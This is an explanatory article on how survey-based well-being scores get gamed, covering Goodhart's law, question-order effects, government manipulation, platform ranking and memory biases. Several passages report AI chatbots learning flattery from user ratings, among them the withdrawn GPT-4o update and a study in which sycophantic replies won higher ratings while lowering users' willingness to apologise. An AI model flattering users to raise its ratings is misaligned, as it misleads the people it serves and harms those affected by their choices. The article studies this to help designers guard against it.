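# Safeguards against gaming of survey-based well-being objectives

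## What a survey-based well-being objective is

A survey-based well-being objective is a score that an organisation computes from people's answers about their own well-being and then uses to reward, select or train something. A ministry might fund regional programmes according to the change in residents' life satisfaction. A hospital might tie managers' pay to patients' accounts of how they feel, and a video platform might rank clips by how satisfied viewers say they are. Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings. The optimiser is whoever or whatever gains when the score rises, such as a government, a hospital, a firm or an AI system in training.

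The appeal of a survey-based objective is that citizens judge their own well-being. *A happy choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2020) argues for well-being as the goal of government and bases its case on citizens' own evaluations of their lives, out of respect for their political agency.

A survey answer is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and it can change when the thing it stands for does not. Gaming means raising the score without a matching gain in well-being, whether or not anyone intends it. A manager who happens to send out the questionnaire just after the holidays and a learning algorithm that happens to learn flattery are both gaming in this sense.

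### What the questions look like

The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) recommends standard question wordings to national statistical offices, but companies tend to write their own. The service question in the table comes from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes how Facebook chooses short videos to show people.

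| What people judge | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a whole | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" (OECD) | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |
| Recent emotions | How happy, worried, calm or sad did you feel yesterday? (OECD, paraphrased) | 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time) |
| Sense of purpose | How far do you feel that what you do in life is worthwhile? (OECD, paraphrased) | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |
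| A service | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" (Meta) | 1 to 5 |

Life satisfaction is a global evaluation, a single judgement of one's life or of a whole experience. The OECD treats it as the primary measure, the one to keep if a survey has room for only one question. The phrase "these days" in the question is deliberately vague because interviewers want a considered judgement rather than the respondent's current mood.

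Questions about yesterday's emotions need a large sample, because any one person's yesterday may have included a funeral or a birthday, and such unusual days cancel out only across many respondents. The OECD considers its set of emotion questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer at least 5,000, which rules out a small clinic. The purpose question leaves it to respondents to decide what counts as worthwhile. The OECD warns translators not to turn it into a question about whether life is worth living.

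Statistical offices also ask people how satisfied they are with parts of their lives, such as health, work or personal relationships, on the same 0 to 10 scale. Satisfaction with a service is even narrower and further from well-being. For example, someone can find that a video matches their interests perfectly and still regret the next morning that they stayed up to watch it.

### Learning from a survey and rewarding by it

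Close to 90% of the OECD's member states collect data on life satisfaction. A statistical office that publishes the average and the share of people who answer 4 or below is using the survey to learn how satisfied people are. A government can use the same questionnaire to pay a region for raising the average, and then somebody gains when the answers go up.

Besides the optimiser, the body that runs the survey and the people who answer it also affect the score. The survey body draws the sample, asks the questions and calculates the score. The optimiser has the motive to push the score up, but the survey body has most of the means, because it decides the order of the questions and which answers to discard. Only the respondents know what their true answers would be, and they may have their own reasons for shading them, particularly if they know what the answers will affect. On a video platform,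 the company is usually both optimiser and surveyor, so it has both the motive and most of the means.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. Marilyn Strathern restated it in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation started to target the money supply, and each country picked the measure of money that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that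 he meant this as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

Strathern's version is too strong if one takes it literally, since some targets go on being useful. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give the idea more exact content. In their terms a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Their simplest model has M = G + error, where M is the measured score and G the real goal. Suppose that the error averages zero, and that G and the error both follow bell curves and vary independently. The expected value of the goal at a given score m is then

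E[G | M = m] = μ + r(m − μ), with r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

where μ is the average. If real differences between programmes and errors of measurement are equally large, r is one half. A ministry that picks out a programme scoring 2 points above average should expect people in it to be about 1 point better off. The other point is luck.

Nobody has cheated in this example, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the loss is unavoidable with any inexact metric. They also describe other failures that can do more damage. Pushing a score to an extreme can take people into conditions where the usual relationship between the score and well-being doesn't hold. An official can alter the metric directly, as a teacher might change grades. Other people with their own goals can exploit the metric once they know that rewards depend on it. The damage depends on how much power goes into optimising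 the proxy, so they consider the problem especially serious for AI.

### How a rating trains an AI system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an AI model writes several responses to a prompt, raters mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar responses more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Raters judge each response on the spot and seldom learn what happened to the person who acted on it. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an opt-in mode optimised for later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. If the evidence of those outcomes came from questionnaires, this would be a survey-based well-being objective in the full sense.

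Adding even a small amount of user approval to a model's training reward can change its behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the chatbot model GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals. The small group of users who tried the new model before launch liked it, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after starting the rollout. OpenAI had made several changes at once and believes that together they weakened the signal that had held flattery in check, so the problem can't be attributed to the clicks alone.

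### A national happiness index

Governments took up the idea of a well-being objective before chatbot developers did. Bhutan was first, and by 2012 Britain, France, Germany and China had also proclaimed some form of happiness policy. In *Happiness And Public Policies* (2012), the economist Bruno Frey told an expert group appointed by Bhutan's king that a national happiness index would lose its value as information if it became the official goal of policy.

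Frey argued that people answer happiness surveys truthfully because they have little reason not to. Once the government is judged by the result, a left-wing voter under a right-wing government can show disapproval by claiming to be less happy than she is, and a supporter can show approval by claiming to be happier. Nobody can check these answers or predict whether they will raise or lower the average. Frey worried more about the government itself, which could reorder the questions, exclude very unhappy respondents as not serious, or invent happy ones.

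Frey argues from incentives and offers no data on how happiness answers change when they become a target. His evidence of manipulation concerns economic statistics, such as Argentina's official inflation rate of 9.7% when the real rate was about 24%. His argument that respondents would lie is weakened by how little a single answer moves a national average. Respondents would gain almost nothing by lying, though they would also risk almost nothing, and people do use surveys to express approval or disapproval. His argument about government manipulation does not have this weakness, because whoever controls the calculation can change the whole figure. Whether governments should pursue happiness is a separate dispute.

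### Facebook and YouTube

Two platforms went further than most governments by building survey results into the systems that choose what people see. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructed what they did from public posts, interviews, financial reports and employees' research papers.

In December 2017 Facebook's researchers wrote that passive scrolling may make people feel worse, while interacting with people they care about can do them good. A month later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave product teams a new goal, "meaningful social interactions". A panel of thousands of people told the company which content they found meaningful. Its engineers built a model to predict whether a post would lead to a meaningful interaction, and the News Feed ranked posts partly by that prediction. Facebook did not measure well-being at any of these steps.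 It relied on earlier research linking active use to well-being, the panel's reports of what was meaningful, and the model's predictions.

Internal documents that surfaced in 2021 show the weights Facebook gave to different interactions. According to Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to help set them. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without comment 5, and a substantial comment 30, with a discount for interactions between strangers. A reshare without comment therefore counted five times as much as a like, even though many users had told the company that they put little value on having their posts reshared.

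Likes and comments between users increased through 2018, Metz reports, but Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found that many users told the company in repeated surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had discovered that outrage drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. These publishers and parties had become optimisers too, and Facebook had never surveyed anyone about them. The documents also show that Facebook had a second motive for the new goal, which was to stop a decline in users' comments and posts. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, which is fair, but his denial does not address users' complaint that their feeds had got worse.

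YouTube had ranked videos by watch time since 2012. Around 2015, it began adding satisfaction surveys after learning that long viewing did not always mean a good experience. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) explains that YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". Because not every viewer rates every video, a model trained on the survey responses predicts the missing ratings. YouTube also demotes some videos even if viewers enjoy them, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. Stray treats user satisfaction as analogous to well-being for the sake of comparison, but notes that YouTube's public statements had not used the term "well-being".

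Stray found no public evaluation of either change. Facebook did report that related changes to its video recommendations cut time spent on the site by about 5%, so the new objective had a real effect, but outsiders could not tell whether it made anyone better off.

Facebook's ranking team concluded in early 2019 that optimising for meaningful interactions no longer did much to increase visits, and in 2020 the company announced internally that the angry emoji would carry no weight in ranking. By November 2025, a US court had found that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time on content from friends, SpaceDaily reported. Surveys are still used, but for a more limited purpose. The Reels question in the table feeds a model that promotes videos likely to match people's interests. In a trial with more than 10 million users, Meta recorded 5.4% more high survey ratings and 5.2% more engagement.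 Neither figure measures well-being, and the ratings come from the same kind of survey that trained the model. YouTube's current help page, *Recommendations*, still lists satisfaction surveys among the inputs to its recommendations.

AI agents are also starting to decide how much such answers count. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites a recommender's reward function to approximate long-term satisfaction, using about a hundred signals and combinations of signals, including survey responses. Its version significantly outperformed the one human engineers had built. An agent that can search that many combinations will also find more cases where the score differs from the viewer's interests.

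Good wording alone will not close those gaps. A question can work very well in surveys where nobody gains from the answers and still fail once a budget or a training run depends on them. A safeguard has to keep the score tied to well-being even when someone is trying to raise the score.

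## Find the ways a score can rise while lives do not improve

Before choosing a safeguard, a designer needs to know where errors can enter the score. A simple way to keep track of them is to write the average as a sum:

score = W + who + how + pressure + mood + hopes + standards + strategy + falsification + omission

W is the average true well-being of all the people the score is meant to cover. Every other term is an error, measured in points on the answer scale, and can be positive or negative.

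| Term | Where the error comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The people who answer differ from the people the score is about | A clinic surveys only patients who finished their treatment |
| How | Wording, question order, date or method of interview changes the answers | An interviewer asks about politics first |
| Pressure | Someone with power over respondents coaches them or watches them answer | A nurse hands over the form and waits |
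| Mood | A passing feeling colours the answer, including pleasure at flattery | A chatbot praises a user's plan just before the user rates it |
| Hopes | People rate what they expect to gain | A doctor promises a full recovery, and the patient gives top marks that day |
| Standards | The same answer comes to mean something else (response shift) | After years of pain, a bearable day counts as "satisfied" |
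| Strategy | People shade their answers to influence what happens next | An opposition voter claims to be less happy than she is |
| Falsification | Someone changes, deletes or invents answers | An office adds happy respondents who do not exist |
| Omission | The question leaves out or underweights something people value | Parents' satisfaction today misses what their children will gain from school |

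Nobody can observe W, so nobody can fill in this sum with real numbers, but it is still useful for thinking about changes. An error that stays the same from one round to the next drops out of the comparison. For example, a questionnaire that irritates people equally every year gives averages that are too low, but the change between years can still be right. Errors that change between rounds can raise the score without any rise in W, so rewarding a higher score gives an optimiser a reason to look for errors it can easily change.

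Some errors also cancel within a single survey round. Among 1,000 people, chance influences such as a rainy morning or recent good news usually move the average by less than a tenth of a point on a 0 to 10 scale. A larger sample reduces this effect further, but it doesn't reduce an error that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, express this danger as r(x) = h(x) + b, where r is the happiness someone reports in circumstances x, h is the happiness they feel, and b is the bias. Researchers often defend happiness questions by showing that the answers correlate with other signs of happiness, such as how much people smile. But b can depend on x, in which case reports may correlate well with feelings overall and still rank two situations in the wrong order. If a hospital's budget depends on the answers,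 that rule is part of x, so studies done before the rule provide little evidence about b under it.

### How much question order can matter

Gallup, the polling company, measured one of these errors almost by accident. From January 2008 it phoned 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day and asked them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Because 2008 was an election year, interviewers first asked political questions, such as how people planned to vote or whether they approved of the president. The average rating shifted when these questions changed, and in January 2009 Gallup stopped asking them of a random half of its respondents.

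Deaton (2012), in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, found that the half of respondents who had just answered the political questions placed their lives about 0.6 of a rung lower than the other half. The average fell by about the same amount over 2008, the year the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average that much. In April 2009 Gallup added a bridging question after the political ones, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives, and the gap shrank to less than 0.1 of a rung.

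Americans' average ladder score, before any correction, rose on 6 April 2009 in the largest change in three years. Income per head would have had to more than double to produce a real improvement of that size. An official whose bonus depended on the ladder could have earned it by adding one sentence to the questionnaire. The raw figures also show the public recovering from the crisis in spring 2009, while unemployment was still rising. After Deaton corrected for question order, the average at the end of 2010 was still below its January 2008 level.

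Subtracting a fixed 0.6 would not solve the problem. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. The same questionnaire would therefore lower scores more under an unpopular government than under a popular one. The effect can also persist through much of the survey. About 16 questions later, people who had been asked about politics first were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, although Deaton found no change in how many reported smiling, enjoyment or happiness the day before.

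Other question orders raise the score. *How happy are you?* found that, in a phone survey in Myanmar, the share of respondents who were happy was 7 percentage points higher when the happiness questions came at the end of the interview than when they came at the start. In *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, university students rated their lives as a whole more highly if they had first rated separate parts of their lives, and their answers were also more reliable and more valid. This kind of gaming is hard to police, because a manager who adds those questions raises the score and can truthfully say that the survey has improved. The simplest defence is to keep the question order fixed while rewards depend on the score. If the order has to change, the survey body can give each version to a random half of respondents for a while, as Gallup did, and measure the difference in scores.

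### A catalogue of manipulations

Gallup had nothing to gain from a higher ladder score. In *Political economy of happiness*, Frey and Gallus (2013) consider a government that would gain from a higher score, and list what it could do to a national happiness index. They regard some reactions as desirable, such as cutting unemployment, and call the rest dubious or illegitimate. Their labels concern good democratic conduct. Laws differ between countries, so the last column here is only a rough guide.

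| Manipulation | How it raises the score | Frey and Gallus's label | Legal or fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about well-being before politics | Avoids the drop that Deaton measured | Dubious | Legal |
| Survey in spring or on Valentine's Day | Catches people in a better mood | Dubious | Legal |
| Exclude prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill, and include visitors | Replaces low answers with high ones | Dubious | Usually legal |
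| Send reminders only to people likely to be happy | Leaves unhappy people among the non-respondents | Dubious | Usually legal, unless the office hides it |
| Drop very unhappy answers as "outliers" | Removes the bottom of the scale | Dubious | Legal under an open rule, fraud if the office conceals it |
| Adopt a new index | Replaces a bad number with a better one | Dubious | Legal |
| Delete unhappy answers or invent happy ones | Changes the data directly | Illegitimate | Fraud |

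The legal ways to raise a score may be the more dangerous ones, because a government can defend them in public. Frey (2011), in *Subjective Well-Being, Politics and Political Economy*, points out that officials can often give a good reason for leaving a group out, which shields them from criticism. Prisons are hard to survey, for instance, and a few respondents do answer at random. Frey compares this to schools with test targets, some of which have induced weak pupils to stay away on test day.

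Excluding a few respondents can raise a score noticeably. If the average is 7 and 3% of respondents answer 0, dropping them as "not serious" lifts the average to about 7.2 without improving anyone's life. The choice of survey date probably matters less for a life-satisfaction target. In Deaton's data, people's reported emotions improved slightly on Valentine's Day and much more around Christmas, and they were better at weekends. Ladder scores hardly varied across the week, so an official could gain more by timing the survey if the target were yesterday's mood.

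Frey and Gallus also imagine a government that hands out a happiness pill. Unlike the other tricks, the pill would raise people's feelings along with their answers. Whether it counts as gaming depends on what well-being includes. If well-being is feeling good, the pill improves it, but if it also includes whole-life goods such as achievement, the score can rise while those goods stay the same or decline.

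None of this shows that a government has ever rigged a happiness index. Frey and Gallus cite the Argentine case and the European Commission's 2010 finding that Greece had deliberately misreported its deficit and debt, but both concern economic statistics. They expect a happiness index to be manipulated more, because voters would watch one number and nobody could check it against observable prices or quantities. The difficulty of checking is a good reason for concern, but the attention could also deter manipulation, since opposition parties and journalists would be watching the same number.

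### Would respondents answer strategically?

In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), Frey and Gallus discuss Frey's worry that voters would overstate or understate their well-being to reward or punish the government. They think the only drawback, a possible twinge of conscience, would deter few people. These errors may not cancel out the way the effects of the weather do, because the government's supporters and opponents are rarely equal in number.

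In a large survey, one answer hardly moves the average. Among 1,000 people, a respondent who says 3 instead of 8 lowers the score by 0.005. But if many people shade their answers just to register a protest, the small shifts add up. Suppose every supporter of the government adds half a point and every opponent takes half a point off. A government with 60% support then gains a tenth of a point and loses it again if its support falls to 50%, so the index partly measures the government's popularity.

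The objection fails altogether in small groups. On a ward with 20 patients, the same false answer moves the average by a quarter of a point. Patients know whose pay is at stake, and they may well inflate their answers to protect a nurse they like.

Frey and Gallus do not test their claim. A clean test would tell a random half of respondents that money or a minister's reputation depends on their answers, tell the others nothing, and compare the averages. The nearest evidence comes from surveys designed for other purposes. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding* used Gallup's daily interviews and found that apparently neutral questions, such as how the economy is doing, draw more or less partisan answers depending on their wording and on what else is in the survey. *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction* used ladder answers from 6,536 Americans between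 2002 and 2010 and found that Republicans' answers were more sensitive to the political climate than Democrats'. Neither result distinguishes people who pretend to feel worse when the other party is in power from people who do feel worse.

Andreoni and colleagues tested deliberate misreporting more directly, though not in a political context. In three online surveys with about 1,600 participants in total, they asked people to imagine an event such as a break-up, the death of a loved one or a promotion. Participants rated how happy they would actually be from 1 to 7, and also gave the rating they would report in a survey. People who had recently been through such an event answered both questions about the past. The gap between the two answers is the misreporting that people admit to. It was substantial after some events and minimal after others, and where it was large, people said they would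 understate their happiness.

The method relies on people truthfully reporting their own dishonesty. Andreoni and colleagues tested it in a separate task where they knew the distribution of true outcomes across the group but not any individual's outcome, and it measured lying accurately in that task. A later version of the paper adds that people who expect to exaggerate their happiness also report being happier at the time.

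People do knowingly misreport how they feel, even when nothing depends on their answers. That makes it plausible that they would also shade their answers for political reasons, but it does not show that voters would use a happiness survey to punish a government.

### Honest answers to an incomplete question

A score can mislead even when nobody lies or tampers with it. Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball argued this in a reply to Frijters and colleagues' case for well-being as the goal of government. The published version omits the passage, but Kimball printed it in a blog post, *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*. They argued that a well-meaning government on a fixed budget will look for whatever raises life satisfaction most per pound. If life satisfaction gives too little weight to something people value, the government will shift spending away from it.

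Suppose each extra million a city spends on parks raises both residents' well-being and the survey score by 2 units. A million spent on schools raises well-being by 3 units but the score by only 1, because most of the benefit comes years later and adults asked to rate their lives "these days" don't count it. A city that tries to maximize the score will move money from schools to parks, and each million it moves raises the score by 1 and lowers well-being by 1. This can happen even if the sample is perfect and every answer is honest. The score may have been a good proxy before it became a target, because the city spent more on both parks and schools in prosperous years.

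In *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2020) cite an earlier study of hypothetical choices. People in that study were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that real survey questions give too little weight to what money buys. It could also mean that people choose badly, and psychologists have found that faulty memories of past experiences lead people to choose against their own preferences. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues respond that the gap persists in conditions where such explanations are less plausible, but they still treat the matter as open.

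The wording of a question also affects what it leaves out. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* asked respondents which parts of life, what stretch of time and which other people they had in mind as they answered. Their replies differed from what researchers assume, and small changes in wording shifted them. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* reports that the ladder question Gallup uses brings both to mind. A government that switches from a satisfaction question to a ladder therefore changes which goods count, even if it isn't trying to make itself look better.

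Frijters and colleagues think a measure can be useful without being perfect. Their example is the quality-adjusted life year, which health services use to compare treatments by the length and quality of life they add. Critics objected to the early versions and researchers improved them over about two decades, but the health system made more rational decisions in the meantime. This is a fair answer for a ministry that spends slowly and listens to its critics, but it is less reassuring for an AI developer, because a training run can finish before anyone notices what the survey question failed to measure.

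### What flattery does to a rating

A rating that a chatbot user gives immediately after a reply misses nearly everything that happens afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both the rating and some of what it misses. They first tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement, flattery or validation. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using posts where the community had voted that the poster had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases.

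Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then looked at the effects. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns.

| Outcome | Flattering compared with critical replies |
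|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% to 15% higher |
| Stated likelihood of returning for advice | 13% higher |
| Belief of being in the right | 62% and 43% higher in the imagined dilemmas, 25% higher in the live chats |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower in the imagined dilemmas, 10% lower in the live chats |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism. Telling people that the adviser was an AI made them rate it lower but did not weaken the effect of flattery on their judgement, so a warning label would probably not help much.

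A developer who trained on these quality ratings would select for flattery. The experiments do not prove that the flattered participants ended up worse off, since Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, not well-being. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The comparison also lacked a neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Even so, the score rose while the measured outcome worsened, which should worry a designer, and the ratings left out the friend or relative who never got an apology.

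### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The four failures that Manheim and Garrabrant describe have names, and the errors in the sum fall under them roughly as follows.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Errors in a well-being survey |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scorers also chooses lucky ones | Chance differences in mood and in who answers |
| Extremal | Optimisation leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Omission, flattery beyond what raters normally meet, shifted standards |
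| Causal | Whoever set the target intervenes and breaks the link between score and goal | Changes to sampling or questions, falsification by the target-setter |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the score for their own ends | Pressure, raised hopes, strategic answers, falsification by those who gain |

The parks and schools example belongs under the extremal variant. Satisfaction was a tolerable guide while the city funded both, and its failure to account for schooling began to matter only as the budget became lopsided.

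Causal failures include interventions that look harmless. Well-being affects survey answers partly through mood, so a clinic could raise scores by serving cake before handing out the questionnaire. A ministry could teach optimism in schools, which might improve pupils' lives but also lead them to give higher ratings for the same level of well-being. Scores from before and after the lessons would then not be comparable.

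The cobra effect is one of the adversarial failures. It is named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the person with the incentive finds and changes a cause of the score that had previously been constant or unnoticed. A good record from before the reward is therefore weak reassurance. If no manager coached patients before the bonus existed, no one can tell from the old data how many points coaching adds.

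*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The first objection matters for survey design because a voter who distorts her answer, a manager who coaches patients and a regional office that invents respondents all count as adversarial, but stopping each takes quite different measures. The category can also depend on who commits the act. Deleting unhappy answers is a causal failure if the ministry that set the target does it, but an adversarial one if a hospital does it to win the ministry's money. The four variants help to spot failures a designer has overlooked, while the separate error terms are better for choosing what to do about them.

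El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure has very large errors (the tail of the error's distribution). Long tails make these failures more likely.

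Falsification can produce such a tail. Suppose the honest scores of 100 hospitals all lie within half a point of one another. If one hospital adds a full point by inventing answers, it wins a prize for the top score regardless of how its patients' lives are going. If it used money meant for care to fund the deception, the prize rewards it for making its patients worse off.

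## Choose between asking about moments and asking about a life

A survey can ask people how they feel right now, many times over, or ask them once to judge a whole experience or their whole life. An optimiser can game both formats in different ways. Answers about the present depend little on memory, but they miss anything that makes a life better without making any moment feel better. A single judgement can cover more of a life, but it relies on patchy memory.

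### How experience sampling works

Experience sampling, which health researchers call ecological momentary assessment, records feelings as they occur.

1. Researchers choose a period and the hours of the day to cover. Across 633 studies of health behaviour, *Understanding health behaviours in context* found a median length of 14 days.
2. Software splits each day into windows and picks a random moment in each.
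3. At that moment the person's phone buzzes, and they answer a few short questions about how they feel right then. One set of items, in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, includes "I feel cheerful", "I feel lonely" and "I feel stressed".
4. Researchers average each person's answers over the whole period and then average across people. Pooling all the answers at once would give more weight to people who answer more prompts.

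Because the survey asks about random moments, quarrels and good lunches count toward the average in proportion to how long they last. Passing moods, which are a source of error in a life-satisfaction survey, are part of what this survey measures.

Most of the studies with random prompts in *Ecological Momentary Assessment Studies of Binge Eating in Non-Clinical Populations* sent them between about 9 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the number ranged from 3 to 10 a day. Some researchers instead use fixed times or ask people to report whenever a particular event happens. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of a smoker who fills in a form with every cigarette. Reporting by event works for research on smoking but would be a poor basis for a reward, because respondents choose which events to report.

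In research studies, people answer roughly four prompts in five. The rate was 81% in the review of 633 studies and 79% in *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*, which calculates that the rate in a new study could fall anywhere from 49% to 93%. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* followed 626 people in Ireland, Germany, France and the Czech Republic for nine days. They answered only 63% of their prompts, which came at seven random times a day and also when a tracker detected a long sit or a walk. Published rates can also be too high because some studies drop participants from the analysis, as *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research Among Adolescents* found in 13 of 48 studies. It also found that people answered 91% of once-a-day diaries but 77%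 of prompts that came several times a day.

Which prompts go unanswered matters more than how many. In the four-country study, people answered fewer prompts at weekends than on weekdays, and fewer in the afternoon and evening than in the morning. Deaton found that Americans' emotions were better at weekends, so an unweighted average would be too low, and an organisation could raise it by sending more reminders on Saturdays. Giving each day of the week equal weight removes that error, but it doesn't correct for prompts people ignore because of what is happening at the time, such as a quarrel.

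Asking people repeatedly about their feelings might also change those feelings. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) prompted 313 students in Germany either three or nine times a day for a week. Mood showed no systematic trend in either group, although the students became surer of what they were feeling. Most of the earlier studies they review also found no drift in mood, but in one, positive feelings declined. In another, rising happiness was associated with frequent prompts among people low in depression and with infrequent prompts among people high in depression. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* found no drift in positive or negative feelings in a study of suicidal thoughts.

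This is fairly reassuring, but none of these studies could detect a shift that came with the first prompt, since there is no reading from before it. Repeated questions could also change how people report their mood without changing the mood itself, by shifting people's standards or tiring them out, as *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* warns.

### A cheaper relative

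The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues developed the day reconstruction method, an alternative that needs only one session. *As cold as a fish?* describes the procedure. People first write a diary of the previous day, divided into episodes such as breakfast, the journey to work or an evening with friends. They know that nobody else will see the diary, and writing out the whole day keeps them from dwelling on the most memorable events. Then they report when each episode began and ended, what they were doing and how they felt.

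Since the answers include start and end times, the survey body can weight each feeling by the length of the episode. A three-hour wait in a clinic then counts for much more than a ten-minute chat with a nurse. But the patient still rates the whole three hours with one figure from memory.

### What memory does with an episode

To rate a past experience, people have to recall how they felt and then combine those feelings into a single judgement. Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and thinking about it*, argue that both steps are prone to error. The best-known error is the peak-end rule, in which people rely heavily on the most intense moment and the last one. It is accompanied by duration neglect, in which the length of the experience hardly affects the judgement.

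*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an experiment with short films, one of them showing an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously as they watched and gave an overall rating at the end. A weighted average of the peak and the final moment predicted the overall rating well, and taking length into account did not improve the prediction.

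Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results of this kind. Peak-end scores had a correlation of 0.58 with overall judgements, and duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak and end did. The two predictors are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, since an episode with a terrible worst moment is usually worse throughout. But a clinic that earns money from patients' ratings has a reason to improve the peak and end rather than the whole episode.

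Suppose a patient reports pain once a minute during a procedure, from 0 to 10.

| Readings | Total pain | Average of peak and end | Average per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 14 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 2, 4, 8, 4, 2 | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2, 4, 8, then two minutes at home without pain | 14 | 4 | 2.8 |

The second patient has the same pain as the first, then two more minutes of it. Total pain rises from 14 to 20, while the average of peak and final pain falls from 8 to 5. A clinic could therefore improve its ratings by prolonging patients' pain.

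Momentary scores can be gamed too, as the last column shows. If the readings stop when the procedure stops, lengthening the procedure also lowers the average pain per reading, from 4.7 to 4.0, and the clinic still gets its bonus. The comparison is correct only if both cases cover the same period. Over the same five minutes, the short procedure averages 2.8 and the long one 4.0.

### The colonoscopy trial

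*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested a less painful ending to the procedure in a trial of 682 outpatients at a Toronto hospital. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, which often hurt at the time of the trial. For a random half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable but much less painful than the earlier part of the procedure.

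Staff opened a sealed envelope with the instruction only after the tube had gone in as far as it would go, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. Patients did not know which group they were in. They marked their pain on a screen every minute. After the drugs had worn off, they rated the total discomfort and ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist.

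| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (10 cm scale) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst experience on the list | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

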